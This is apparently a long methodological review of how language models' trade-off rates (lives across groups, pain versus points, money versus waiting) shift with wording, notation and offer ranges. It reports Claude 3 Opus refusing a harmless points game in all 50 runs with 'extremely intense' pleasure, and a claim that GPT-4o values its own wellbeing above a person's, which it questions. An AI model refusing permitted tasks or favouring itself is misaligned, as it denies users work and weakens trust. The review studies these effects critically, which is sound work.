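It is less clear what changed in the model's answers. If two groups have utility curves with the same slope a, they trade at e^((b_X − b_Y)/a). This rate moves towards 1 if the model treats the groups more alike, which shrinks the gap between b_X and b_Y, or if it gives more weight to the number of lives, which raises a. The reworded prompt states both numbers twice, so it is quite possible that a rose. If the gap stayed the same, a would have to become 3.6 times as large to lower the rate from 6.2 to 1.7. The rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the fitted slopes could.

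### News or an exclusive choice?

In the first reply, Mazeika accepted part of the criticism. The researchers had deliberately written the options as news to be judged against an assumed baseline, and had not designed them to be mutually exclusive. Mazeika added that a prompt that called them mutually exclusive would describe different states of the world, so the utilities shouldn't be expected to match exactly.

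The critic answered that the published rates were then not about the value of lives in the ordinary sense, and gave an example. News that someone in Nigeria has been saved from dying of malaria is good. The same news from the United States is partly bad, because malaria is so rare there that a case raises the chance of an outbreak. You could value both patients equally and still much prefer the first report, but a researcher who applied this method to your answers would conclude that you value Nigerian lives more.

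According to Mazeika, the experiment avoided this problem because people have terminal illnesses everywhere. The researchers had also considered that a model might assume patients in some countries are more likely to be saved anyway because of differences in healthcare. They tried adding the phrase "who would otherwise die", and Mazeika reported that the sizes of the utilities were quite robust to it. Mazeika then argued that options containing this phrase clearly do exclude each other. The critic pointed out that this contradicted the first reply, unless the phrase itself made the difference. The critic also asked why spelling out exclusivity had shrunk the gaps so much if it was already clear, but the exchange ended without an answer.

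Some algebra shows how much the news reading would have to explain. Suppose a consistent chooser values each life in group X at v_X, and assumes that a fraction s_X of the group will be saved even if it picks the other option. Choosing X's option then saves only N_X(1 − s_X) additional people. The two options balance when

v_X N_X (1 − s_X) = v_Y N_Y (1 − s_Y),

so the measured rate, in lives of Y per life of X, is

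N_Y / N_X = (v_X / v_Y) × (1 − s_X) / (1 − s_Y).

Stating the deaths in the options sets both fractions to zero and leaves v_X / v_Y. For the news reading to explain the whole drop in the American rate, the last factor must have been about 3.75 under GPT-4o's original wording. The assumed fraction saved anyway would then have to be 73% for terminally ill Americans, even if it were zero for Japanese patients. The corresponding figure for Christians, compared with atheists, is 77%, and it is hard to see why the assumed fractions for those two groups would differ at all.

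The formula leaves out bad news of the malaria kind, and a language model may not choose consistently. Still, the news reading fits the $30 answer much better than it fits the gap between religions. A model answering with a single letter may also respond partly to the names of the groups, though neither side tested this. The original wording puts one name in each option, so any favourable or unfavourable association with a name affects the choice directly. The new wording puts both names in both options, which may cancel much of that effect.

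### Which wording produced the published figure?

The released code contains two versions of the terminal-illness outcomes, one with "who would otherwise die" and one without. The critic found that the notebook published with the code loads the version without the phrase and that the notebook's output includes a plot identical to the paper's chart of countries. Arctotherium says instead that the chart came from a measure called "deaths". The conference version of the paper describes the outcomes only as "N units of X", which fits all three.

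The critic's account has better support because it rests on the notebook and its output, but Mazeika didn't confirm it in the exchange. If the original prompt lacked the phrase, a model could assume that some patients would survive anyway, and the published rates may partly reflect guesses about healthcare. If the prompt included it, the original wording was already closer to the reworded version, and the drop is harder to explain as the result of a clearer question.

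### When does a new wording change the question?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, use "stability" for the assumption that a measured value belongs to the model and is not an artifact of the evaluation. Their paper is about surveys of cultural values, but exchange rates depend on the same assumption. For the reason Fisher gives, a shift under a new wording is evidence against stability only if the question's meaning stayed the same. The audit in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) avoids this problem by changing only whether a sentence is negated, so it is known in advance how the answer should change.

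Experiments on human lives rarely allow such an exact manipulation. As a weaker test, researchers can list the facts about the outcomes that each version states or that a careful reader would infer from it. If the lists match, a shift in the rate is an artifact. If one list includes a fact that the other version leaves open, the question may have changed, and the shift alone can't show whether it did.

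In that case, the next step is to supply the missing fact while leaving the options unchanged. For the terminal-illness experiment, a sentence above the original options could state that exactly one group will be saved and that everyone in the other will die. If GPT-4o's rate then falls from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, the missing fact would account for the whole shift, and the two original versions would have been different questions. If the rate stays at 6.2, the cause must be something else in the reworded options, such as the repeated names or the explicit mention of deaths, and the shift is an artifact. If the rate falls to 3, the missing fact would account for about 56% of the shift, measured in logarithms, and the wording would account for the rest.

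Mazeika's check with "who would otherwise die" is a partial version of this test. The phrase supplies some of the missing information, and if the rates did barely move, that points towards an artifact. But Mazeika gave no rates for the comparison, and a model could take "otherwise" to mean "without treatment" rather than "if you choose the other option".

In another result from the same paper, by contrast, new words probably do change the question. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which they measured by offering years of healthy life to "you". In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the critic found that the value of these years fell sharply when the question included a note that "you" meant an AI assistant. It fell further when the question offered them to an AI assistant without using the word "you". The note makes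 clear who receives the benefit, and it isn't obvious what a year of healthy life would mean for a computer program. The lower value is therefore a reasonable answer to a different question, and the original finding may not show selfishness.

Even when a shift comes from a missing fact, which rate to report depends on the claim. The original wording suits a claim about which of two headlines GPT-4o would prefer to read. A claim that it would trade American lives for Japanese ones requires options that exclude each other, so 1.7 is the better estimate there. No one's life depends on the model's answer to either prompt, and the critic doubted that the rates would carry over to situations where lives do.

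### The later paper and newer models

The conference version of *Utility Engineering* keeps the original template and the figure of roughly ten American lives. It adds a limitation that bears on the dispute. An outcome has value only relative to a baseline, and the prompts don't state one. For example, a model might give little value to a cure for cancer if it treated cancer as already cured. Mazeika and colleagues write that they found little distortion from this in practice.

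They also asked "Which of these choices would you select?" instead of "Which option do you prefer?", translated the questions into six other languages and changed the labels on the options. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with one another. However, none of these changes adds information about what happens to the group that isn't chosen. Exchange rates can also change a lot while the correlation stays strong, because correlation is unaffected when every gap shrinks by the same proportion. The logarithms of the critic's rates for Nigeria, Japan and the United States correlate at more than 0.99 across the two wordings, even though each gap shrank by about 70%. Three countries are too few to prove much, but the correlation would also stay high with more countries if all the gaps shrank by the same proportion. Mazeika had also said that reasoning before answering brought the rates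 much closer to 1:1, but the conference version doesn't report those rates.

In October 2025, Arctotherium published results from models newer than GPT-4o, using the exchange-rate experiment with categories such as race, sex and immigration status. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, a white person's life was worth about an eighth of a black person's and an eighteenth of a South Asian person's. GPT-5's answers valued racial groups almost equally except for white people, whose lives were worth about a twentieth of the others'. Grok 4 Fast's answers valued lives about equally across race and sex.

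Large rates therefore didn't disappear with GPT-4o. But this rerun followed the original method, so the same objection about unstated deaths applies. If the clearer wording also removed 72% of the gap for GPT-5, a ratio of 20 would shrink to about 2.3. This only illustrates how much could depend on the wording, since the effect may be quite different in another model.

The October results include an accidental test of wording, because "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" are the same people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked the first label highest, at more than 40 times the value of native-born Americans. It ranked the second next to last, above only officers of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Changing the label shifted the rate by a factor of more than 40, far more than the critic's rewording did in GPT-4o. The two labels suggest different political views in the prompt's writer,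 but the facts about who is saved are the same, so the shift is an artifact by the test above.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), covers more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and uses new questions. A model compares two named people, companies or countries, gives a brief reason and then chooses. There are four questions about people. One is "Who do you care about more?" and another asks which of the two the model trusts more to do the right thing. Asking several questions shows whether a ranking depends on any one of them. But caring about someone differs from trusting them, so a high rank on one of these questions and a low rank on the other is not evidence of an artifact.

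The dashboard also names countries without specifying a number of inhabitants, such as 10 or 100, so its scores show how strongly a model favours one country over another but not how many lives in one it would exchange for a life in the other. They can't show whether GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5 would come closer to 1:1 than GPT-4o did, under either wording.

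## Do numerals, number words and verbal labels give the same rate?

Numerical scores and verbal labels can give very different switch points, sometimes at opposite ends of the scale. But a label such as "intense" doesn't mean the same as a score of 7 out of 10, so the difference isn't necessarily an artifact. It is still unclear whether "20 euros" and "twenty euros" give the same trade-off rate, because the studies closest to that question tested arithmetic and comparisons, not trade-offs.

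It helps to separate three changes that a researcher might make to an amount:

| What changes | Example | Same information? |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | "20 euros" or "twenty euros" | Yes |
| Unit | 60 minutes or 1 hour | Yes, if the conversion is exact |
| Scale | Pain of 7 out of 10, or "intense" pain | No |

If a trade-off rate shifts when only the notation or the unit changes, the shift is an artifact, because both versions state the same facts. This is slightly less clear for currencies, since converting Hong Kong dollars into US dollars depends on the day's exchange rate. No rule converts "intense" into a number. One reader may place it at 6 and another at 8 without either misunderstanding the word. A shift between numeric and verbal scales may therefore show only how the model interprets the labels.

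### Points against pain

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) made an early comparison of two scales by testing nine models in a simple game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and the prompt tells it to maximise points. In the pain version, picking 3 also brings momentary pain, and in the pleasure version, picking 2 brings momentary pleasure. In both versions, a model that responds to the feeling should pick 2 and give up one point. The switch point is the intensity at which the model moves from 3 to 2, and it expresses the worth of one point in pain or pleasure.

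The prompt gave the intensity either as a score from 1 to 10 or as one of eight labels. The labels ran from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain and to "exhilarating" for pleasure. Keeling and colleagues ran each version 50 times. When the prompt included no pain or pleasure, all nine models took three points every time. Four of them switched away from three points within the range on at least one scale, and the table shows the levels between which their majority choice changed.

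| Model | Pain, score | Pain, label | Pleasure, score | Pleasure, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 to 3 | mild to moderate | above 10 | above the top label |
| GPT-4o | 2 to 3 | below the lowest label | 4 to 5 | moderate to intense |
| GPT-4o mini | below 1 | below the lowest label | below 1 | very mild to mild |
| Command R+ | 5 to 6 | intense to very intense | 4 to 5 | moderate to intense |

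GPT-4o changed its choice as pain increased only when the levels were given as scores, and GPT-4o mini changed its choice as pleasure increased only when they were given as labels. With the other scale, each model already gave up the point at the lowest level offered. Its switch point was therefore censored, so the lack of a switch doesn't mean that the model ignored that scale.

GPT-4o's answers are hard to reconcile even if we allow for different readings of the labels. It accepted a pain of 1 out of 10 in 96% of runs, but "extremely mild" pain in only 10%. On the numerical scale, its acceptance rate falls to 10% between 4 (22%) and 5 (2%). To be consistent, GPT-4o would have to read "extremely mild" as about 4.5 out of 10, which few people would. GPT-4o mini instead responded to "extremely mild" pleasure as if it were weaker than 1 out of 10. It gave up a point for a pleasure of 1 in 90%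 of runs, but for "extremely mild" pleasure in 2%. Labels therefore don't consistently make feelings seem stronger or weaker than numbers do.

The prompts also differ in how much of the scale they describe. Prompts with a score describe both ends, such as "no pain" and "worst pain imaginable", even when the score is 1, while prompts with a label don't mention the other seven labels.

Models also don't always rank verbal labels in the intended order. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain in almost every run, but went back to taking three points when the pain was "excruciating", which was meant to be worse. GPT-4o chose "extremely intense" pleasure every time, but "exhilarating" pleasure in only 46% of runs. A logistic fit assumes that the labels go up in equal steps, so a reversal at the top distorts it. Keeling and colleagues suggest that the models missed the intended meanings, or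 that safety training made them respond cautiously to some words. Claude 3 Opus, for example, refused to play in all 50 runs with "extremely intense" pleasure, and some of its refusals mentioned addictive substances. When pleasure was given as a score instead, it refused once in 500 runs.

The researchers don't compare the two scales quantitatively because one has ten levels and the other has eight. Equal numbers of levels still wouldn't give a shift factor, because a verbal label like "moderate" can't be divided by a number like 2.5.

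### The same game inside Gemma

No sensible translation between the scales could explain some of the differences. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, repeated the game with Gemma-2-9B-it, a small Google model whose weights are public. The model avoided pain almost completely on both scales, but it gave up a point for pleasure in 97.79% of valid answers with scores and 0.25% with labels.

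These percentages combine all intensities. With scores, only 11 of 497 valid answers went against the pleasure, too few to bring the share of answers favouring it below half at any single score. Gemma's switch point for pleasure was therefore below 1 out of 10 on the numerical scale and above "exhilarating" on the verbal one. A consistent chooser with these switch points would have to find exhilarating pleasure less intense than a pleasure of 1 out of 10, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the extra text that comes with a score or a learned response to words like "exhilarating".

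Bianco and Shiller also used linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict pain and pleasure levels from Gemma's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. At the end of the prompt, the best probes explained 80% of the variation in pain scores and about 83% of the variation in pleasure scores. For labels, the researchers measured how well a probe recovered the order from mild to extreme, and the best rank correlations were 0.74 for pain and 0.86 for pleasure.

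The results for scores and labels use different measures, so they don't show which scale Gemma represents better. The researchers also fitted and evaluated each probe on the same prompts, which makes the probes look better than they are. Still, a probe recovered the order of the pleasure labels well even though those labels almost never affected Gemma's choice, so a model may contain information about intensity that it doesn't use to decide.

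To test what Gemma uses, Bianco and Shiller shifted its activations along the direction that separates pleasure prompts from pain prompts. This changed Gemma's preference between 2 and 3 as expected at most of the sites they tried, but the effect was modest and appeared mainly with very large shifts.

To learn more about the two scales, they propose finding the direction using prompts with scores, then applying it to prompts with labels. If it works on both, Gemma probably has a common measure of intensity and treats the scales differently only when making a choice. If it fails, Gemma may have no common measure for the two scales.

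### How notation could affect a choice

Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces called tokens. "Twenty" and "20" produce different tokens, so a model has to learn from its training text that they mean the same thing. Tokenizers also differ in how they split digits. GPT-4o's keeps up to three digits together, so 436 is one token, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's makes every digit a separate token.

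In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave four large models 336 calculations, first in ordinary digits and then in 20 other scripts, such as Thai and Devanagari. The other scripts lowered accuracy by about 66% to 87% on average, depending on the model. The same models could usually name the script and convert its numerals into ordinary digits, so recognising a number is evidently not enough to calculate with it. Naming the script in the prompt didn't help, but a table matching each digit to its ordinary equivalent did.

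The researchers also varied the punctuation, and in their regression, writing 922.436,38 instead of 922,436.38 cut the odds of a correct answer by about 90%. Punctuation can also change the amount a reader understands, since "1.000 euros" means a thousand euros in Germany but could mean one euro to an American. Cedro and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their waiting-time prompts by writing amounts in the form "9 euros and 50 cents".

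Text embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers for search engines, are also sensitive to number formats. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether 13 of these models would match a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" to an answer that said 20% rather than one that said 5%. Average accuracy ranged from 50% (chance) for four-digit whole numbers to 62% for decimals such as 0.8, but those numbers differ in size as well as format. When the researchers changed only the format, from "8%" to "8 percentage", accuracy moved by less than 3 percentage points in most models.

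A trade-off doesn't require exact arithmetic, but it does require a sense of how large each amount is. That makes Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, more relevant. They asked Qwen and Olmo models questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. For numbers r₁ and r₂ with units of size s₁ and s₂, the correct answer depends on

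margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂.

Here the logarithms are to base 10 and the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. A model that converted both lengths to the same unit would respond to the whole margin. Sasaki and colleagues found that two separate cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, predicted the models' preferences better than the margin did. For one Qwen model comparing metric lengths that differed by less than a factor of about 1.6, the cues explained 76% of the variation in preference and the margin explained 2%. When the researchers altered the parts of the activations that carried the cues, the answers changed accordingly.

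If models judge waiting times in a similar way, a change of unit could shift a trade-off rate. Suppose a model's price for a wait is proportional to its judged length, and

ln(judged length) = a ln(number) + b ln(unit size).

If a and b are equal, 60 minutes and 1 hour get the same price. Otherwise,

shift factor (60 minutes / 1 hour) = 60^(a − b).

As an illustration, a small imbalance of a − b = 0.1 gives a factor of 1.5, so an hour priced at €10 would be priced at €15 when written as "60 minutes". A real shift might not follow this formula, because the cues that worked best in the study were coarse, such as whether one number is larger than the other, and because weighing time against money is a different task from comparing two lengths.

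Changing only the notation had little effect in the same study. The researchers removed trailing zeros from the numbers, which all had three decimal places, so that 1.230 became 1.23. This altered 840 of 5,000 comparisons, and the model's decision changed in only 1.7% of them. By contrast, swapping the order of the two quantities changed the decision of Qwen3-4B-Base in about 6% of comparisons.

The 1.7% is reassuring, but most of those comparisons were easy, and a switch point depends on close decisions. About one comparison in nine involved quantities within a factor of 1.6 of each other. If all 14 or so changed decisions were among these, about 15% of the close decisions would have changed.

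### Breaks at round sums

In the waiting-time experiments, Cedro and colleagues found that some models tend to reject rewards of exactly €10, €100 and €1,000, although they accept neighbouring sums. This pattern was clearest for DeepSeek V3 when the user had to wait for an appointment, and for Llama 3.3 70B when a hungry user had to wait for food.

A model that accepts €9.50 but refuses €10 must be responding to something other than the size of the reward. This may be the notation, since the prompt template turns €10 into the unusual phrase "10 euros and 0 cents". Round sums might also look like invented offers. Repeating the offers as plain "10 euros" would help separate these explanations. Asking for reasoning before the answer greatly reduced such reversals in DeepSeek and Mixtral, but it also made the models' switches between refusing and accepting noisier.

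A break matters for the rate because a logistic fit assumes that acceptance rises steadily with the reward. Suppose a researcher makes seven offers, each double the one before, and a model answers as follows every time:

| Offer | €1.25 | €2.50 | €5 | €10 | €20 | €40 | €80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apart from the break at €10, the model switches between €2.50 and €5, or at about €3.50 if we take the midpoint on a log scale. A logistic fit to all seven offers puts the switch point at €7.00, twice as high. The fitted slope k is only 1.8, which makes the model look indecisive across the whole range, although it has a perfectly sharp switch and one odd refusal. Readers could see this problem in the raw answers but not from the fitted price alone.

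Spacing the offers more closely reduces the error that breaks cause in the fitted price much more than the error they cause in the slope. When a model switches sharply and the offers are evenly spaced on a log scale, each break raises the fitted switch point by roughly one step, or about 10% in Cedro and colleagues' design. For a model that switches sharply at €1.82, DeepSeek's fitted price for an hour, a break at €10 would raise the estimate to about €2. Breaks at all three round sums would raise it by about 30%.

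But the single break at €10 would also reduce the slope from a very high value to about 3.3. A slope that is too low makes any shift calculated from a change in acceptance too large.

These calculations are hypothetical, and the paper doesn't report whether the breaks changed any of its prices. The answer depends on the exact offers, since 100 values evenly spaced on a log scale from €0.10 to €1,000 include neither €10 nor €100, while 101 values include both.

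### Testing digits against words

None of the studies described here measures the same switch point with digits and again with words. Deng and colleagues compare "24" with "twenty-four", but in embedding models, which don't make trade-offs.

The waiting-time prompt would need only small changes to test this. One version would offer "12 euros" for waiting "60 minutes", and another "twelve euros" for waiting "sixty minutes". Two mixed versions, with either the money or the time in words, would show which amount causes any shift. A separate question, such as whether twelve euros is more than 11 euros, would check that the model understands the words. The offers should include ten euros, to see whether a break at that sum remains when the amounts are written in words.

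The test would need roughly 1,000 answers per version, compared with 500 in the original experiment. About 35 answers to each whole-euro offer from €4 to €33 would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% shift at the 5% significance level. This assumes a model with a switch point of about €11 and a slope of 4.6, roughly the values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A further version that replaces "60 minutes" with "1 hour" would test the effect of units. If the larger number makes the wait seem longer, the asking price should be lower with "1 hour".

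## Does the range of stakes offered move the switch point?

The range of stakes can move an estimated switch point even with separate presentation, where each offer has its own prompt. The prompt doesn't show whether the study's highest offer is €20 or €1,000, so the range can't affect the model's answer to any one offer. But the estimate also depends on which offers researchers include, what curve they fit, and what they report for a model that never switches.

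A model can compare offers when several appear in the same prompt (joint presentation) or when its earlier answers stay in the context. The range may then change the answers themselves. There is less evidence for this, and only one study comes close to varying the range alone.

### Limits reported as prices

He et al. priced an hour's delay for users in 193 countries, with 49 evenly spaced offers from $1 to $25 and three paraphrases of the same prompt. Under two of the paraphrases, Mistral-Large-3's average price ran from about $9 to $18, depending on the continent. Under the third, its price was $25, the highest offer, in every country.

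The study's upper limit is $25, so if the model priced a country at $10 under one of the other paraphrases, the shift factor is at least 2.5 and could be far larger.

The limit also makes differences between countries look smaller. Over all three paraphrases, Mistral-Large-3's average price is $18.50 in Europe and $16.50 in Africa, a gap of 12%. Without the third paraphrase, the averages are $15.25 and $12.25, a gap of 24%. He and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may distort their estimates. They chose it after a trial in ten countries with offers of $20, $30 and $40, but a limit that suits one wording can be too low for another.

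A limit does more damage when it enters an average with a wide range. Cedro and colleagues report an average price of €252.72 for Mixtral 8x22B, an older model from the same company. It comes from four inconveniences:

| Inconvenience | Mixtral's price | Value in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 60 minutes for an appointment | €7.95 | 7.95 |
| Walking 5 km | €2.84 | 2.84 |
| Waiting 60 minutes for food | below €0.10 | 0.10 |
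| A shock at 50% of pain tolerance | above €1,000 | 1,000 |

The four values sum to €1,010.89, so their average is €252.72. Almost 99% of that average comes from an offer limit that the researchers chose. If they had stopped at €10,000 instead and Mixtral had still refused, the average would be about €2,503, even though the model would be the same.

The median of the four prices avoids this problem, since it is €5.40 whether the limit is €1,000 or €10,000. So does ranking the six models on each inconvenience, as Cedro and colleagues also do, because it requires only the order of the prices. Mixtral is the fourth cheapest by average rank but has by far the highest average price. A geometric mean is less sensitive to the limit than an ordinary mean, but it would still rise from €6.89 with the lower limit to €12.26 with the higher.

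### When a curve never crosses one half

A missing switch point can mean that the range was too narrow or that the model has no switch point. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) found a way to tell these cases apart in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They ask a model to recommend one of two closely matched products, such as two pairs of headphones, and include a selling line like "Recommended by audio experts" in one of the descriptions. They then raise that product's price until the model picks it only half the time. The premium at that point is the price-equivalent of the line.

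The main experiment used eight premiums from 0% to 26%. If the model still chose the promoted product more than half the time at 26%, the researchers reported "26+" and left the result out of rankings. If it chose the product less than half the time at equal prices, they reported "at most 0". Claude Sonnet, for example, picked the product marked "Only a few left in stock." in 19% of equal-price trials. Finding its switch point would require offering that product at a discount, which the range didn't include.

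GPT-4o's result was 26+ for a pair of coffee machines, one with the line that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it and the other with the line that 1 out of 10 buyers returns it. A wider range would probably have located this switch point, because GPT-4o is very sensitive to price. When the researchers offered it two identical products with no selling line, it chose the 10% more expensive one in only 1% of trials. In a later experiment with premiums up to 60%, they measured a price-equivalent of 34% for an expert endorsement on one pair of headphones.

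Amazon's Nova Micro, by contrast, kept choosing the promoted product in near 70% of trials for three selling lines, even at a premium of 110%. With two identical products, it chose the more expensive one in 37% to 50% of trials at every premium from 2% to 80%. Because it barely responds to price, a wider range of premiums may never produce a switch point. It would be a mistake to read "110+" as a very strong response to advertising, and Buecheler and colleagues leave these results out of their comparison between models.

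An average that looks complete can also include a value known only as a bound. For the line "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers," GPT-4o's price-equivalent was between 10% and 19% for five pairs of headphones and above 26% for the sixth. The researchers report the median of the six, 12.9%, which, unlike a mean, doesn't require an exact value for the sixth pair.

### Where the offers fall

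Even if the lowest and highest stakes stay the same, the offers between them can affect the estimate. Before their main experiment, He and colleagues tried 20, 49 and 100 offers between $1 and $25, spaced either evenly in dollars or evenly on a log scale. Some of the resulting prices for an hour, in dollars, were:

| Model and country | 20 even | 20 log | 49 even | 49 log | 100 even | 100 log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
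| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Switzerland | 9.7 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3.5, Switzerland | 23.7 | >25 | 24.2 | >25 | 23.1 | >25 |
| Mistral-Large-3, Switzerland | 16.8 | >25 | 19.0 | 17.1 | 17.5 | 22.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3, Afghanistan | 12.3 | 21.5 | 20.8 | >25 | 15.0 | 15.5 |

DeepSeek's price hardly changes. Gemini's depends on whether the offers are spaced evenly or logarithmically, probably because its switch point is near the top of the range, where log spacing puts few offers. With log spacing, only four offers are at least $20, compared with 11 of 49 with even spacing.

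Mistral's price for Afghanistan more than doubles between two of the columns. The type of spacing can't fully explain this, since the results for 49 and 100 even steps also differ. He and colleagues describe the results for those two settings as highly similar, which is accurate for DeepSeek but not for Mistral. One possible cause is that the grids contain different sums. With 49 even steps, every offer is a whole or half dollar, while 100 steps include amounts such as $12.15. A model that reacts to particular sums, as some did at exactly €10, would give different answers on different grids. Chance variation between runs may also contribute.

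The shape of the fitted curve creates another dependence on range. A logistic curve must eventually rise to 100%, but a model may never accept that often. Suppose a model refuses every offer below €10 and accepts 80% of all offers from €10 upwards, however large they are. Its acceptance rate passes one half at €10. With many offers spaced evenly on a log scale, a logistic fit gives:

| Range offered | Fitted switch point |
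|---|---|
| €2.50 to €40 | €13 |
| €0.10 to €1,000 | €26 |

The model behaves identically in both rows, but the wider range includes many more refusals of large sums. The curve can fit them only by rising later and more slowly, which doubles the estimate even though the model's judgement hasn't changed.

Buecheler and colleagues avoid most of this by interpolating linearly between the two neighbouring premiums where the share choosing the product falls below one half. If 60% choose the product at a premium of 12% and 40% at 18%, the estimate is 15%, regardless of the choices at distant premiums. For the line about buyers keeping the product, interpolation gave 22.3% for GPT-4o on headphones and a logistic fit gave 19.5%.

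Interpolation has its own weakness, because it relies on very few answers. For one selling line, Claude Haiku's share was exactly one half at a 6% premium, then rose again before it finally fell. The researchers treat the first point as noise, so their rule gives a price-equivalent of 9.8%. Their formal definition, taken literally, would give 6.0%.

### Why a visible range might change the answer

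Psychologists have long known that people judge an amount partly by the amounts around it. Parducci (1965), in *Category Judgment*, proposed range-frequency theory, in which a judgement combines an item's position between the lowest and highest items with its rank among them. For an amount x in a list of n amounts, counting ranks from the smallest,

judgement = w × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) + (1 − w) × (rank − 1) / (n − 1),

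where w is the weight on position. Take offers of €1, €2, €5, €10 and €20 for an hour's wait, and let w be one half. The €10 offer is 47% of the way from the lowest to the highest and beats three of the other four, so its score is 0.61. In a list of €1, €10, €50, €100 and €200, the same €10 scores only 0.15. A model that accepted every offer scoring above 0.5 would switch between €5 and €10 on the first list and between €50 and €100 on the second.

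In "Decision by Sampling" (2006), Stewart, Chater and Brown proposed that people value an amount only by its rank. People compare the amount with a sample of others, drawn from both memory and the situation, and its value is the share of the sample that it exceeds. This offers an explanation of loss aversion. Small payments are common in everyday life, while income tends to arrive in larger sums, so a $50 loss ranks higher among losses than a $50 gain does among gains. People would therefore seem to dislike losses more than they like equal gains, even if they had no special aversion to losses.

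Walasek and Stewart (2015), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, tested this on people. Participants accepted or rejected a series of even-odds bets in which gains and losses each ran up to either $20 or $40. When gains ran to $40 and losses only to $20, the estimates showed ordinary loss aversion. With equal ranges it largely disappeared, and when losses had the wider range it reversed. The theory predicts this because a $20 loss is the worst in a range that ends at $20 but falls near the middle of one that ends at $40.

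However, the groups had also faced different bets. André and de Langhe (2021) objected that the estimates of λ, the weight on losses relative to gains, might differ for that reason alone. When they used only the bets that all the groups had seen, λ no longer differed. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart agreed in their reply, but pointed out that the groups still accepted those shared bets at very different rates. So the range seemed to affect people's choices, but λ was a poor measure of that effect.

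Some evidence suggests that language models also judge outcomes relative to their context. It comes from bandit tasks, in which a player learns the rewards of several options by trying them repeatedly. People who learn about options in fixed pairs often undervalue a good option later if its partner was better (*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, 2024). *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) adapted such a task and found relative-value biases in language models too. But these tasks don't involve trading one good for another, so they don't show how context affects an exchange rate.

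### Rating outcomes alone or together

The most detailed comparison of separate and joint presentation concerns ratings of feelings. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in an even-odds lottery, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Two models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, did the task in three ways: rating each outcome in its own prompt, rating the outcomes one by one with their earlier ratings in view, and rating the whole list at once.

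The researchers fitted a power curve, rating = β × amount^ρ, to the ratings, separately for gains and losses. The exponent ρ measures how fast feelings grow with money. Ten times the money gives ten times the rating when ρ = 1, where the curve is a straight line, but raises the rating by only about 60% when ρ = 0.2.

| Model and outcome | ρ, rated alone | ρ, earlier ratings in view | ρ, rated together |
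|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, gains | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Kimi K2.5, losses | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5-nano, gains | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5-nano, losses | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

In single prompts, the two main models responded almost as strongly to small sums as to large ones. Seven other chat models, tested only in single prompts, also had low exponents, and all nine models fell between 0.01 and 0.37. When the two main models could compare outcomes, their ratings became nearly proportional to the money. The same happened in a second experiment about stock prices, where the exponents rose from 0.26–0.43 to about 0.98.

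Joint presentation also changes the answer format to one long list of numbers, which alone might lead the model to spread them out. The middle column is better evidence that comparison matters, because the model still gives one rating at a time. The prompts for that column are longer, though, and the runs behind the averages varied a lot, with some producing nearly straight lines and others something close to a step.

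Kimi's joint ratings look very much like what range-frequency theory predicts. Its fitted curve reaches +50, the top of the scale, at a gain of £12, the largest sum on the list. GPT-5-nano's line is just as straight but reaches only about 18 at £12. Rating the outcomes jointly straightened both models' curves, but only Kimi's ratings matched the range of outcomes to the range of the scale.

The balance between gains and losses also moved. In single prompts, eight of the nine chat models rated a £1 gain as more intense than a £1 loss, the reverse of loss aversion. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which rated losses as more intense below about £2 and gains as more intense above it. Llama 3.1 405B, which had no chat training, also favoured gains, so the pattern probably doesn't come only from training models to sound positive.

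Kimi rated a £1 gain 3.1 points stronger than a £1 loss when it rated each outcome alone. There was no clear difference when it could see its earlier ratings, and it rated the loss 1.4 points stronger when it saw all the outcomes together. GPT-5-nano still favoured the £1 gain by 4.6 points when it could see its earlier ratings, but the difference disappeared when it rated everything together. In the stock-price experiment, both models favoured gains only when they rated outcomes alone.

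These are large changes, and they would matter a great deal if models chose according to their ratings. Consider a sure sum against an even chance of £12 or nothing. If value follows Kimi's curve for gains, the sure sum worth as much as the gamble is

12 × 0.5^(1/ρ).

With ρ = 0.20 this is 38 pence, and with ρ = 0.96 it is £5.83, so the price of the same gamble would differ by a factor of about 15. But Kimi didn't choose that way. Even when it saw each choice separately, it took the gamble in at least 94% of cases where the gamble had the higher average payoff. Models of choice based on the ratings didn't reliably do better than models based on money alone.

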